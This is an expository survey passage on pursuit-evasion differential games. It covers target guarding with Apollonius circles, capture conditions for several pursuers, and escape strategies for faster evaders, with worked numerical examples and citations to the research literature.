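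In *The Multi-pursuer Single-Evader Game*, Von Moll, Casbeer and colleagues (2019) describe the geometric solution as a saddle point only in the open-loop sense, where both sides fix their courses at the start. When both sides can react, the capture time it predicts is a lower bound on the value of the game.

With more than two pursuers, the two-pursuer game gives an upper bound on capture time. The pursuers calculate how long each pair would take to capture the evader under optimal play. The pair with the shortest time plays its saddle-point strategy while the others use pure pursuit. The pursuers switch pairs only when another pair would be faster, so capture takes no longer than the time first calculated for the best pair. *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024) also builds on the two-pursuer solution, with a positive capture radius.

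For the equilateral triangle with k = 1.25, the bounds are 1 and 3.11, so the value is quite uncertain. If the best pair's aim point lies in the safe region of the whole team, the two bounds are equal and the game is solved from that state. Pachter and his co-authors conclude that the geometric rule is optimal for both sides when the evader starts outside the triangle formed by three pursuers, or when that triangle has an obtuse angle. The difficult cases are those where the evader starts inside an acute triangle. In simulations from 1,000 random starts of that kind, ties became rarer as the pursuers' speed advantage grew, but at every speed ratio they can still occur from some starts.

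The guarantee of the best-pair rule can come with slower capture. Von Moll and colleagues compared three rules from the symmetric start with k ≈ 1.11, against an evader that runs straight for a gap.

| Pursuers' rule | Capture time |
|---|---|
| Steer between aim points that nearly tie | 1.28 |
| Always head for the current best aim point | 1.40 |
| Best pair | 2.19 |

The best pair did badly because it ignored the third pursuer. It first headed for a point on the far side of the evader, although the third pursuer already blocked that way, and turned around only when the evader reached the line between the pair. Of the three rules, blending nearly tied aim points caught the evader fastest on every straight course simulated, but Von Moll and colleagues have not proved that it guarantees any particular capture time.

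## How do pursuers keep an evader away from a target?

When an evader is trying to reach a target such as a harbour or a building, the pursuer succeeds if it catches the evader even one metre short, however long the chase takes. Isaacs called this the **target-guarding problem**. In its game of kind, the evader wins by reaching the target before capture. In its game of degree, the payoff is the evader's distance from the target at capture, so the roles are reversed, with the pursuer maximising the payoff and the evader minimising it.

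Isaacs gave both players the same speed. The points they can reach at the same moment then form the perpendicular bisector of the line between them, and both head for the point on the bisector nearest the target. Venkatesan and Sinha, in *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited*, solve the case of unequal speeds, where the Apollonius circle replaces the bisector.

A pursuer with speed 2 starts at (0, 0) and an evader with speed 1 starts at (6, 0). The Apollonius circle has its centre at (8, 0) and radius 4, so the evader's dominance region is a disc that reaches as far left as (4, 0). If the target is the line x = 5, the pursuer cannot defend it, because the evader gets there after 1 unit of time and the pursuer needs 2.5. If the target is the line x = 3, both players should run to (4, 0). They arrive together at time 2, with the evader 1 unit short of the line.

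### Can the pursuer hold the evader inside the disc?

The evader can run straight to any point inside the disc and wait there, and no pursuer strategy can stop it. It is harder to show that the pursuer can defend a target outside the disc, because the pursuer must make sure that capture happens inside the disc wherever the evader runs.

If the pursuer can see the evader's current heading, it can keep the disc from ever extending beyond its original edge. Let q be the point where the evader's present course leaves the disc, and let the pursuer head for q too. Both would arrive at the same moment, so the triangle formed by the pursuer, the evader and q shrinks towards q without changing shape. The disc shrinks towards q by the same factor, and since q lies on the edge of the old disc, the new disc lies inside the old one. The same argument applies each time the evader changes course.

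In the usual set-up, however, the pursuer sees only positions. For a straight target line, the verification theorem still settles the matter. Let V be the gap between the disc and the line. If E and P are the positions of the evader and the pursuer, the disc has centre (k²E − P)/(k² − 1) and radius k|E − P|/(k² − 1). Differentiating the gap shows that the evader can shrink it at a rate of at most

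k√(k² + 1 − 2k cos θ)/(k² − 1),

where θ is the angle between the direction from pursuer to evader and the perpendicular that points from the line towards the evader's side. A pursuer that heads for the disc's nearest point to the line widens the gap at exactly this rate. In the example, both rates are 2/3 at the start. They cancel, as the Isaacs equation requires when the payoff contains no running time, and V is smooth until capture.

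For targets of other shapes, researchers set up and solved a separate game each time. Many stated that the pursuer could confine the evader to the initial disc but gave no strategy for doing so, and two natural candidate strategies fail.

### Pure pursuit and the problem of two targets

Pure pursuit guarantees the earliest possible capture, but it lets the evader leave the disc. In the example, if the evader runs straight at some angle from "directly away", the formula for straight courses gives a capture time of 4 + 2 cos(angle). At a right angle, the evader gets to (6, 4) before capture, about 0.47 outside the disc. At 68°, it reaches y = 4.40. A target line at y = 4.2 lies outside the disc, so a pursuer can protect it by steering for the disc's highest point. Pure pursuit lets the evader reach it.

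The second candidate is to defend whichever part of the target is in most danger. Michael Dorothy, Dipankar Maity, Daigo Shishika and Alexander Von Moll test this idea in *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games*. Their evader runs between two parallel target lines, with the pursuer directly behind it. The pursuer picks the line nearer to the disc and heads for the point of the disc closest to that line. The plan looks sound as long as the evader heads for the same point, because that line then stays the more threatened one for the rest of the chase.

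The evader can beat this pursuer by running straight ahead, towards neither line. If the pursuer first protects the right-hand line, the disc shifts left as the pursuer moves right. The left-hand line then becomes the more threatened one, and the pursuer turns back. Its heading switches rapidly between the two aim points, and it moves towards the evader at a speed of only k²/√(k² + 1). If k is below about 1.27, this is less than the evader's speed, so the distance between them grows and the disc grows with it.

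For instance, let k = 1.2, with the pursuer 1 unit behind the evader and the target lines 3 units to either side. The disc has radius 2.73, leaving a gap of 0.27 on each side. While the pursuer chatters, the distance between pursuer and evader grows by about 0.08 per unit of time. After 1.28 units of time the disc touches both lines, and the evader can turn and run for either of them. In the game of two cutters and a fugitive ship, chattering at a tie did not delay capture beyond the value, but here it makes the pursuer lose from a position where it could have won.

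The pursuer could instead commit to running straight at the evader for a short time whenever the two lines are nearly tied, an option Dorothy and colleagues also consider. The length of the commitment would have to suit the speed ratio, and someone would have to work out the evader's best reply, probably separately for each target.

### A law that works for any target

Their own solution gives up an arbitrarily small margin. Let c₀ and R₀ be the centre and radius of the initial disc, and draw a fixed disc around it with the same centre and radius R₀ + δ, where δ is any positive number. During the chase, let c and R be the centre and radius of the current disc, and let r̂ be the unit vector from the pursuer to the evader. The pursuer runs at full speed in the direction of

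z = k(R₀ + δ − R) r̂ + (c − c₀).

Whatever the evader does, capture then happens inside the fixed disc, within a finite time.

The first term points at the evader, and the second corrects for the drift of the disc. At the start the disc has not moved, so the pursuer heads straight at the evader. If the evader runs to one side, the centre of the disc moves that way and the pursuer turns with it. When δ is small and the evader holds its course, the pursuer soon heads almost exactly for the point where that course leaves the initial disc. The pursuer does not see the evader's heading, but it can infer it from how far the disc has drifted.

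The proof follows the space between the current disc and the edge of the fixed one. Write S = R₀ + δ − R and y = c − c₀. The space is narrowest on one side, where it is S − |y|, and widest on the opposite side, where it is S + |y|. Their product is

Q = S² − |y|²,

which starts at δ². The product is easier to handle than the narrowest space alone, because |y| has a kink at y = 0, where every chase begins.

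Differentiating Q splits its rate of change into a part for each player. If the pursuer follows the law, then

dQ/dt ≥ 2k/(k² − 1) · (|kS r̂ + y| − |S r̂ + k y|).

The first length is the pursuer's contribution, and the second is the most that any evader heading can subtract from it. The square of the first exceeds the square of the second by (k² − 1)Q, so while Q is positive, the bracket is positive and Q rises. Q therefore never falls below δ². The narrowest space can never close, because Q would then be zero. So the current disc, which always contains the evader, stays inside the fixed disc.

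Q also grows by at least a fixed percentage per unit of time, and it cannot exceed (R₀ + δ)², so the chase must end. The resulting time limit is very loose. With δ = 0.1 in the example, it is about 46, while pure pursuit guarantees capture by time 6. Dorothy and colleagues use it only to show that the evader cannot delay capture forever.

The margin cannot be zero, since z would then vanish at the start and give no direction. Yan, Mi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* that a pursuer needs the margin because it doesn't know the evader's heading. It may set off towards a different point of the circle, and this small mistake is safe only if the pursuer guards points that it reaches strictly before the evader. The heading z varies continuously with the positions, so an evader cannot make it switch rapidly back and forth.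 In the two-target example, when the evader runs straight ahead, a pursuer that uses the law follows it and gains ground.

Several results follow almost at once:

- **Any target.** The pursuer can guard a target if and only if the initial disc contains no point of it, whether the target is one region or many scattered pieces. It can set δ to half the distance between the disc and the target.
- **Any cost of location.** Suppose the payoff is some continuous function of the place of capture. Its value is the minimum of that function over the initial disc. The evader can secure it exactly, and the pursuer can come as close to it as it likes.
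- **Limited sensing.** Under the law, the distance between the players never exceeds its starting value, so a pursuer whose sensors reach the evader at the start will not lose it.

The law also works against an evader whose top speed the pursuer doesn't know. A faster evader has a larger disc, and if the target line in the example is moved to x = 3.6, the disc touches it when the evader's speed is 4/3. The pursuer can play as if the speed were just under 4/3. This protects the line against any slower evader, and no strategy can protect it against an evader with speed 4/3 or more. Estimating the true speed during the chase therefore doesn't help in the game of kind. It can help if the payoff is the distance from the target, because a pursuer who overestimates the speed guards a larger disc than necessary.

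### Several pursuers

Against N faster pursuers, the evader is safe only in the intersection of its N dominance regions. If g(x) is the cost of a capture at the point x, which the pursuers maximise and the evader minimises, the value is

V = min g(x) over all x in D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ D_N,

where D_i is the dominance region against pursuer i.

Two pursuers can protect a target that neither could protect alone. For example, suppose two pursuers with speed 2 start at (0, 6) and (0, −6), the evader starts at (6, 0), and the target is the line x = 2.5. The disc for either pursuer extends left to x = 2.34, past the line, so a lone pursuer cannot protect it. The overlap of the two discs extends only to x = 2.71, at the corner where the circles cross, so the pursuers together can stop the evader about 0.2 short of the line.

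With point capture, the pursuers do not have to coordinate, because each can apply the pursuit law to its own disc. The evader cannot leave any of the slightly enlarged discs before a pursuer captures it, so capture happens close to where the discs overlap. The formula covers any number of pursuers if the payoff depends only on the place of capture. When the payoff is capture time, however, the pursuers have to agree on an aim point, and the value is still unknown for some positions of three pursuers.

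The formula also avoids the curse of dimensionality. With four pursuers and a fixed target, the state has ten coordinates, far too many to solve the game on a grid. The formula only requires a search over the possible capture points, which have two coordinates regardless of the number of pursuers.

The pursuit law assumes point capture. For a positive capture radius, researchers had to show that the formula satisfies the Isaacs equation. Fu and Liu (2023) did so in *Justification of the geometric solution of a target defense game*, for any number of faster defenders and any convex target with a smooth enough boundary. Because the target is convex, there is a single best capture point for all the players to head toward. With several defenders, the value function has kinks, and they argue that it is a viscosity solution because it is continuous. Huang and colleagues object that continuity is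 not enough, since the swimmer's false zigzag solution is also continuous.

Huang and colleagues carry out the test at the kinks without assuming convexity. They require only that g be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes at a bounded rate. The distance to any closed set has this property, so the result covers targets of any shape. The pursuers can have different speeds and capture radii, and the result holds in two or more dimensions.

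The proof uses the fact that the angle between any two points on the edge of a dominance region is smaller as seen from the pursuer than as seen from the evader. In the two-target example with k = 1.2, the two aim points are about 80° apart as seen from the pursuer and about 100° apart as seen from the evader. At a tie, the viscosity test uses mixtures of the gradients that belong to the tied points. Because the evader's directions differ more, its part of the gradient cancels more in the mixture than the pursuer's part, which gives the inequality the test requires.

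Without convexity, the value exists but there may be no saddle point in feedback strategies. If there are several best capture points, the current positions do not determine a heading for the pursuer, and the two-target example shows what can go wrong if the pursuer picks one. Huang and colleagues therefore let the pursuers see the evader's current control, as nonanticipative strategies do. Each pursuer heads for the point where the evader's present course leaves the evader's dominance region against that pursuer, and all these regions shrink inward. The evader's best reply is to run to any of the best points and wait there. A real pursuer would have to estimate the evader's heading with some delay, and Huang and colleagues leave open how much worse the pursuers would then do.

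### Where the disc no longer applies

These results hold only for simple motion and a faster pursuer. Without simple motion, the dominance region is not a disc. Venkatesan and Sinha conclude that a lone pursuer guarding a single point against a faster evader can do no better than go to that point and wait.

A positive capture radius can only help the pursuer, so the pursuit law still protects every target outside the disc. But the disc then overstates how far the evader can get. With a capture radius of 1, the evader in the example can get only as far left as x = 4.33, so the pursuer can defend a line at x = 4.2 that would be lost according to the disc. The formula of Huang and colleagues accounts for the capture radius, but their strategy requires the pursuer to know the evader's heading. Yan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a law like the one for the disc works for the egg-shaped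 region that replaces it.

The law can tolerate obstacles if they are far enough away. The pursuer always heads for some point of the evader's current disc, so before capture it stays within the area covered by the enlarged initial disc and the triangle formed by the pursuer's starting point and its two tangents to that disc. If this area contains no obstacle, the guarantee is unchanged. Otherwise the shortest routes may bend around corners, and the pursuers need other strategies.

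### Defending a moving target

In **active target defence**, the target itself can move. Garcia and colleagues model an aircraft, an attacking missile and a defending missile, with point capture and both missiles k times as fast as the aircraft. The defender can reach every point on its own side of the perpendicular bisector between the missiles before the attacker does, so the target escapes if it can cross the bisector before the attacker catches it. For fixed positions of the missiles, the barrier is one branch of a hyperbola with the missiles at its foci. The attacker wins only if the target is closer to the attacker than to the defender by more than 1/k of the distance between the missiles. If k = 2 and the missiles are 10 km apart, the target must be more than 5 km closer to the attacker. Where the target can escape, the payoff is its distance from the attacker when the defender intercepts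 the attacker, as in *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015). Under point capture, a defender slower than the attacker cannot stop it, because the attacker can go around. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015) covers a defender faster than the attacker. *Three-Dimensional Active Defense of a Surface Target* (Zhao, Ji and Zhao, 2026) confines the target to the ground or the sea while the missiles, both with positive capture radii, fly above it. If all three moved freely in space, the game would reduce to the plane through them, but with the target tied to the surface, the best interception point generally lies outside that plane. Earlier barriers for missiles with capture radii assumed that the attacker flies straight to the point of capture. Zhao and colleagues prove that it does better by veering away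 from the defender before it strikes.

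## How many pursuers are needed when the evader is as fast as they are, or faster?

A lone pursuer cannot catch an equally fast evader in open space, but several can force capture if they start in the right places. If the evader is faster, the number needed depends on the capture radius.

### Surrounding an equally fast evader

The **convex hull** of a group of pursuers is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three pursuers it is the triangle with the pursuers at its corners. With simple motion, point capture and equal speeds, the pursuers can force capture if and only if the evader starts strictly inside their convex hull. Petrov, in *Multiple Capture of Coordinated Evaders in the Linear Group Pursuit Problem*, credits this 1976 theorem to Boris Pshenichnyi.

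The evader can escape if it starts outside the hull or on its edge. Some straight line through its starting point then has every pursuer on the line or on one side of it. The evader runs at right angles to this line, away from the pursuers. If all speeds equal 1, the evader is a distance t from the line after time t. Each pursuer started either elsewhere on the line or behind it and would have to travel more than t to reach the evader, so no pursuer ever catches it.

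If the evader is strictly inside the hull, the pursuers use constant bearing navigation. Let nᵢ be the direction from the evader to pursuer i, rᵢ the distance between them, and v the evader's velocity. Pursuer i matches the evader's sideways motion, which keeps nᵢ constant. Both move at speed 1, so the pursuer has as much speed left along the line between them as the evader has. If the evader is moving partly towards the pursuer, the pursuer uses that speed to approach, and rᵢ shrinks at rate 2v·nᵢ. If the evader is moving away, the pursuer copies its whole velocity, and rᵢ stays the same.

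Inside the hull, every heading leads partly towards at least one pursuer, because otherwise the line at right angles to that heading would have all the pursuers on one side. The largest of the numbers v·nᵢ is therefore positive for every heading. It varies continuously around the circle of headings, so it has a smallest value δ > 0, and δ stays the same throughout the chase because the directions nᵢ do. At every moment some distance shrinks at a rate of at least 2δ and none grows, so a pursuer reaches the evader by time

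(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/2δ.

If the evader slows down, the pursuers can use more of their speed to close in. The distance between at least one pursuer and the evader then shrinks at a rate no less than the smaller of 2δ and 1, so the pursuers still capture the evader in finite time.

Suppose three pursuers stand 10 units from the evader at equal angles. If the evader runs midway between two of them, its heading is 60° from each, both distances shrink at rate 2 cos 60° = 1, and capture comes at time 10. If it runs straight at one pursuer, capture comes at time 5. The evader lasts longer by changing course. When it runs at right angles to the direction of one pursuer and 30° off the direction of another, only its distance to the second shrinks, at rate 1.73. If it lets each distance shrink almost to zero before turning to the next, it lasts about 5.77 units of time per pursuer, or 17.3 in all,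 and no other evasion lasts longer against this strategy. The formula, with δ = ½, gives a looser upper bound of 30. Pshenichnyi's theorem covers only the game of kind, which concerns whether capture occurs, so a different pursuit might be quicker.

Two pursuers are never enough in the open plane, because their convex hull is a line segment, which has no interior. In three-dimensional space the smallest sufficient number is four. *Simple pursuit of one evader by a group* (Chikrii and Prokopovich, 1992) extends the problem to players whose velocities come from arbitrary closed, bounded sets. Its conditions guarantee capture but are necessary only in some cases.

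### Lions in a bounded arena

A wall prevents the evader from running away forever, so fewer pursuers are needed. One pursuer is still not enough under point capture, as Besicovitch's strategy for the man in the lion-and-man problem shows.

The man draws a line through himself and the centre of the disc, then runs a distance a at right angles to it, into the side without the lion. The lion cannot reach him during the run, for the same reason that pursuers cannot reach an evader outside their hull. By Pythagoras, the run adds a² to the square of his distance from the centre. He then draws a new line and runs again. If the lengths of the runs add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, he survives forever without hitting the wall.

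For instance, in a disc of radius 10 he can start at the centre and make runs of length 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on. The squares of these lengths add up to 41.1, so he never gets more than 6.41 from the centre. To survive 50 units of time he needs 12,367 runs, the last about 0.0004 long. Bopardikar and Suri (2018), in *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas*, point out that the lion can get arbitrarily close to the man but never catches him. Jiří Sgall proved that the lion does catch him when the two take turns to move.

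Two lions can catch the man in the disc. They also use constant bearing navigation, but if both are in line with him, one of them first steps aside. Let n₁ and n₂ be the fixed directions from the man to the lions. Any full-speed heading that takes him closer to neither lion has a component in the direction −(n₁ + n₂). The wall prevents him from going that way indefinitely, and whenever he comes back he moves closer to at least one lion. His distances to the lions therefore limit how far he can come back in total. Together with the size of the disc, they also limit how far he can go out in total, so the chase ends in finite time.

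If this rule would take a lion through the wall, the lion instead runs to the point of the arena nearest to where the rule would put it. In a convex arena this point never moves faster than the lion can run, and the lion still catches the man when the rule would put it at his position.

The same argument works for n lions in n dimensions. Hallard Croft proved that n lions can catch the man in an n-dimensional ball and that he can escape n − 1 of them. Petrov studies regions with flat walls, in a game where two evaders always move identically. His condition for capture treats the outward direction at a wall as an extra pursuer. Alexander, Bishop and Ghrist, in *Capture Pursuit Games on Unbounded Domains*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for capture in convex regions that extend forever in some directions but not others. The condition depends on which directions these are, and the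 players take turns moving at equal speeds.

### When one pursuer cannot make the capture alone

In Bopardikar and Suri's game, hyenas hunt an equally fast lion, which kills them if fewer than m reach it together. Bopardikar and Suri call this number k, but k is the speed ratio here. The players take turns, and each can move up to one unit per turn.

A smaller region replaces the convex hull: the set of points for which every line through the point has at least m hyenas on each side, counting those on the line. Bopardikar and Suri prove that the hyenas can bring down the lion exactly when it is strictly inside this region. Otherwise, some line through the lion has fewer than m hyenas strictly on one side. The lion escapes by running towards that side at right angles to the line, because the other hyenas never catch up and those in front are too few to bring it down. If the lion is inside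 the region, the hyenas keep it there by keeping their directions from the lion fixed. Whichever way it moves, its heading is within a fixed angle, smaller than 90°, of the directions of at least m hyenas, so it gets closer to them. A hyena that gets close early has to hold back until enough others are ready.

In the plane this takes at least 2m + 1 hyenas, because a line through the lion and one hyena must leave m others strictly on each side. For m = 2, five hyenas are enough. If they stand at the corners of a regular pentagon, 10 units from its centre, the lion must be inside the smaller pentagon enclosed by the diagonals. The sides of this smaller pentagon are 3.1 units from the centre, and those of the full hull are 8.1 units away. In a bounded convex arena, m hyenas are always enough.

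Petrov studies a version in which several pursuers must reach the same evader but may arrive at different times. This version applies to a target made of several blocks, all of which the pursuers must damage to disable it.

### A faster evader and the count that blocks every heading

Constant bearing navigation can fail when the evader is faster (k < 1). A pursuer can match the evader's sideways speed only if the evader's heading is within an angle arcsin(k) of the direction to that pursuer. On any other heading, the evader gets past the pursuer.

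This angle gives a popular way to count pursuers. The Apollonius circle now surrounds the slower pursuer, and the evader is outside it. In *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020) draw the two tangents from the evader to the circle. If the evader runs straight along any heading between them, the pursuer can intercept it. Each pursuer therefore blocks an angle of 2 arcsin(k), so blocking every heading takes at least π/arcsin(k) pursuers.

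| Speed ratio k | Angle each pursuer blocks | Pursuers needed to block every heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 128° | 3 |
| 0.8 | 106° | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 6 |
| 0.25 | 29° | 13 |
| 0.1 | 11° | 32 |

*A cooperative pursuit-evasion game of a high speed evader* calls a formation that leaves no immediate way out "perfectly encircled". Felix Chernous'ko had already shown, in *A problem of evasion from many pursuers* (1976), that under point capture a faster evader can avoid any finite number of slower pursuers while staying close to a straight path chosen in advance. The table therefore does not give the number of pursuers that can catch a faster evader.

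The count fails because it assumes that the evader never turns. Suppose six pursuers with speed 1 stand 10 units from an evader with speed 2, at equal angles, so that they just block every heading. The evader runs for one unit of time towards the middle of a gap, with the nearest two pursuers 30° to either side of its course and the next two at 90°. However the pursuers at 90° move, they fall behind, and after one unit of time they are at least 95.7° from the evader's course. The range of headings between them, ahead of the evader, is then at least 191° wide. Within this range, the two front pursuers block at most 60° each and the two side pursuers at most 30° each, 180° in total. At least 11° of headings are therefore open, and the evader escapes by turning onto one of them and running straight.

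Extra pursuers can cover such an opening for a while, but by Chernous'ko's theorem no finite number can do so forever. Petrov and Shchelchkov (2012), in *To the problem of Chernous'ko*, consider slower pursuers together with others as fast as the evader, and give conditions under which the slower ones make no difference.

### How the evader gets past any number of pursuers

*Evasion Differential Game of One Evader and Many Slow Pursuers* (Ibragimov, 2023) gives a new evasion strategy for Chernous'ko's problem. *Evasion Differential Game of a Faster Evader from Multiple Pursuers* (Ibragimov and Tursunaliev, 2026) extends it to players that also drift towards a fixed point. Without the drift, the manoeuvre against a single pursuer works as follows.

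The evader follows its planned heading until a pursuer comes within a chosen distance a. It then moves sideways, away from the pursuer, at slightly more than the pursuer's sideways speed at that moment, and uses the rest of its speed to go forward. The pursuer therefore cannot line up with it again during the manoeuvre. Once the evader is more than a ahead, it returns to its planned heading, and a slower pursuer cannot catch up from behind.

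For example, suppose the pursuer has speed 1, the evader has speed 2, a = 1, and the evader sidesteps 0.4 faster than the pursuer. The manoeuvre then takes at most 3.33 units of time, the evader moves sideways by at most 4.7, and the distance between evader and pursuer never falls below 0.118. These three bounds scale with a, so a small enough a keeps the evader as close to its planned path as it likes.

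With several pursuers, another one may come close while the evader is still manoeuvring around the first. The evader waits until this second pursuer is much closer than the first was when the manoeuvre began, then interrupts the manoeuvre to sidestep the new pursuer. This sidestep is small enough that the evader stays clear of the first pursuer. Ibragimov and Tursunaliev prove that m pursuers can make at most m(m + 1)/2 such approaches, so the evader makes only finitely many manoeuvres.

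The trigger distances shrink quickly in this construction. If the evader is twice as fast as the pursuers, each distance is less than a thousandth of the one before. Three pursuers can make up to six approaches, so if the first distance is one metre, the sixth is less than 10⁻¹⁵ metres. An evader may often be able to keep farther away, as in the chase with six pursuers. But the proof guarantees only that it never touches a pursuer, which is of little use against pursuers with a net or a warhead.

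### What a positive capture radius changes

If the capture radius is positive, enough pursuers can catch an evader however fast it is. They start at the corners of a regular polygon around the evader, with neighbours no more than two capture radii apart. Every point on the sides is then within reach of a pursuer, so the evader cannot get out. The pursuers all move towards the centre until no free space remains. Starting on a ring of radius 10 with a capture radius of 1, this takes 32 pursuers, and at speed 1 they finish by time 9.

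Fang and colleagues prove capture under the stricter condition that neighbouring pursuers are at most 2k capture radii apart, which keeps every heading blocked at all times. For the same ring and an evader twice as fast as the pursuers, their formula gives 63 pursuers. The fence of 32 shows that this condition is not necessary. In both cases, the number depends on the size of the ring compared with the capture radius, which the popular count of six does not account for.

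Fewer pursuers may succeed against an evader that plays badly. In one of Fang and colleagues' simulations, three pursuers with k = 0.9 and a capture radius of 1 catch an evader that follows a fixed rule for steering away from them. In a test with small robots and k ≈ 0.92, a person steered the evader, and it slowed down when it turned, which gave the three pursuers a chance to catch it. Neither result guarantees capture of a better evader. Garcia and Bopardikar note in *Cooperative Containment of a High-speed Evader* that capture is not certain from arbitrary starting positions. Their analysis uses the Cartesian ovals that replace Apollonius circles when the capture radius is positive.

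### Two slow pursuers that delay an escape

Slower pursuers can also be useful without catching the evader. In Rubio and Ruiz's game of two sensing discs, the value is the time a faster evader needs to get more than R away from both pursuers. The pursuers have speed 1 and the evader has speed 1/k.

After time T, each pursuer is at most T from where it started, so it cannot sense anything farther than R + T from its starting point. Draw a disc of radius R + T around each starting point, and let D(T) be the distance from the evader's start to the nearest point outside both discs. If D(T) < T/k, the evader can run straight to that point and arrive before time T, and the pursuers cannot prevent its escape. The value is the earliest such time:

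U = inf{T ≥ 0 : D(T) < T/k}.

The evader can achieve this time, or come arbitrarily close to it, without seeing the pursuers. If the pursuers start at most 2R√(1 − k²) apart, Rubio and Ruiz give them an explicit strategy that holds the evader until U. While both pursuers are needed, each heads for the evader's current best exit, the corner where the edges of the two discs cross. If the evader is on the line through the pursuers, two corners are equally good exits, and the pursuers must also react to the evader's current heading. Once one pursuer is enough, that pursuer switches to pure pursuit. For larger separations, Rubio and Ruiz prove that a suitable strategy exists but do not give it explicitly.

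In the main example, R = 10, the evader is twice as fast as the pursuers, and the pursuers start at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). An evader at (2, 2) runs to the corner at (0, 16.67) and escapes at time 7.40. The nearer pursuer, which starts 3.61 away, could guarantee an escape time of only 10 − 3.61 = 6.39 by pure pursuit. The table compares this case with two other starting positions.

| Evader's start | Nearer pursuer alone | Both pursuers |
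|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.00 | 9.34 |
| (2, 2) | 6.39 | 7.40 |
| (7, 5) | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The second pursuer helps most when the evader is midway between the two, and not at all when the evader is far to one side. In this example no starting position gives the pursuers more than 10 units of time, which one pursuer could achieve alone by starting at the evader's position. Two pursuers can never surround an evader, so it always has a heading it can take without getting closer to either pursuer.

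When the pursuers are farther apart, the value can jump as the evader's starting point changes. Take R = 1, an evader twice as fast as the pursuers, and pursuers at (−1.1, 0) and (1.1, 0). Their sensing discs leave a gap 0.2 wide, which closes at T = 0.1 as the discs expand. An evader that starts at (0.1999, 0) reaches the gap just before it closes and escapes at time 0.0999. One that starts at (0.2001, 0) arrives too late and must go around both discs, which takes until 0.567. From (0.2, 0), the evader would reach the middle of the gap exactly as it closes. D(T) then equals T/k for an instant but does not fall below it, so this is not an escape, and the value is again 0.567.

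An evader that mistakenly tries for the gap escapes much later. In a simulation from (0.2001, 0), the evader rushed into the closing gap, turned back towards a corner at time 0.1, and escaped only at 0.752. For this speed ratio, such jumps occur when the pursuers start between 1.73R and 2.67R apart, so they can occur even when the sensing discs overlap at the start. If the pursuers start at least 4R apart, the second pursuer never delays the escape.

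The formula for U can also be evaluated for larger teams. Put three pursuers 5 units from the evader at equal angles, again with R = 10 and an evader twice as fast as they are. The evader can then guarantee escape by about time 12.07, which is longer than two pursuers could hold it. Whether three pursuers can hold it that long is an open question, because Rubio and Ruiz's proof relies on two pursuers moving as mirror images of each other.

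## How are games of many pursuers and many evaders split into smaller ones?

When several evaders run for a target at once, the pursuers also have to decide who chases whom. Four pursuers and four evaders in an arena with obstacles have 16 coordinates, far too many to solve the game on a grid. The usual approach is to solve small games with one evader each, then use the results to assign pursuers to evaders. Yan, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games*, trace it back to 2005.

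### From pairs to a matching

Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*, split **reach-avoid games**, another name for target-guarding problems, into pairs of one pursuer and one evader, and solve the game of kind for each pair. They then draw a graph with a dot for each agent and a line from each pursuer to every evader it can stop, either by capturing the evader or by keeping it out of the target forever. A **matching** is a set of lines in which no agent appears twice, and a maximum matching has as many lines as possible. If a maximum matching has m lines, the pursuers can stop at least m evaders, because each matched pursuer can play its winning strategy against its own evader and ignore the rest.

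For example, let the target be everything below the x-axis, and put three pursuers with speed 2 on the axis at x = 0, 10 and 22. The evaders have speed 1 and start above the axis, and capture means point capture. If an evader is at height y and a horizontal distance D from a pursuer, the lowest point of its Apollonius disc is at height

(4y − 2√(D² + y²))/3.

The pursuer can stop the evader if this is positive, that is, if D < √3 y. The table shows who can stop whom.

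| | A at (6, 4) | B at (15, 3) | C at (17, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ at x = 0 | yes | no | no |
| P₂ at x = 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| P₃ at x = 22 | no | no | yes |

The evader nearest to P₂ is A. If P₂ chases A and P₃ chases C, nobody stops B, because P₁ is too far from B. If P₁ chases A instead, P₂ can chase B, and the pursuers stop all three evaders. Matching algorithms search for chains of swaps like this one, and when no chain adds another pair, the matching is as large as possible. This search stays fast for large teams, whereas trying every way to pair n pursuers with n evaders means checking n! assignments.

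The pursuers can recompute the matching during the chase. As long as each matched pursuer keeps playing a winning strategy, its pair stays winnable, so the guaranteed number never falls. It can rise if an evader plays badly.

If all pursuers have the same speed and all evaders have the same speed, one solution of the Isaacs equation in four coordinates covers every pursuer-evader pair. Chen and his co-authors computed it in about 30 minutes on a grid with 45 points per axis. Updating the matching then only requires looking up each pair's current positions in that solution.

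They also give a method that needs less computation, path defence, for pursuers at least as fast as the evaders. The pursuer defends a shortest path across the arena that has the target behind it. The evader's image is the point on the path that is as far from one chosen end as the evader is. The image never moves faster than the evader, so a pursuer that reaches it can stay with it. If the evader reaches the path, it meets its image there and the pursuer catches it. The calculation only has to check whether the pursuer can get to such a path in time. With 30 paths it took under five seconds and found over 95% of the area found with 937 paths. But path defence misses some pairs in which the pursuer could win. From one start with four agents on each side, the full solution matched four pairs and path defence matched three.

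### Evaders that no single pursuer can stop

The guaranteed number can be too low because the graph leaves out cooperation between pursuers. If C is removed from the example and B is moved to (16, 3.2), B is 6 units to the side of both P₂ and P₃, and either of them alone would have to be within 5.54. The maximum matching therefore has only one line, for A.

B can reach the axis anywhere between x = 16.47 and x = 19.53 against P₂ alone, and anywhere between x = 12.47 and x = 15.53 against P₃ alone. These intervals do not overlap, so B cannot beat both pursuers to any point on the axis. Together, P₂ and P₃ catch B at least 0.2 above the axis, while P₁ stops A.

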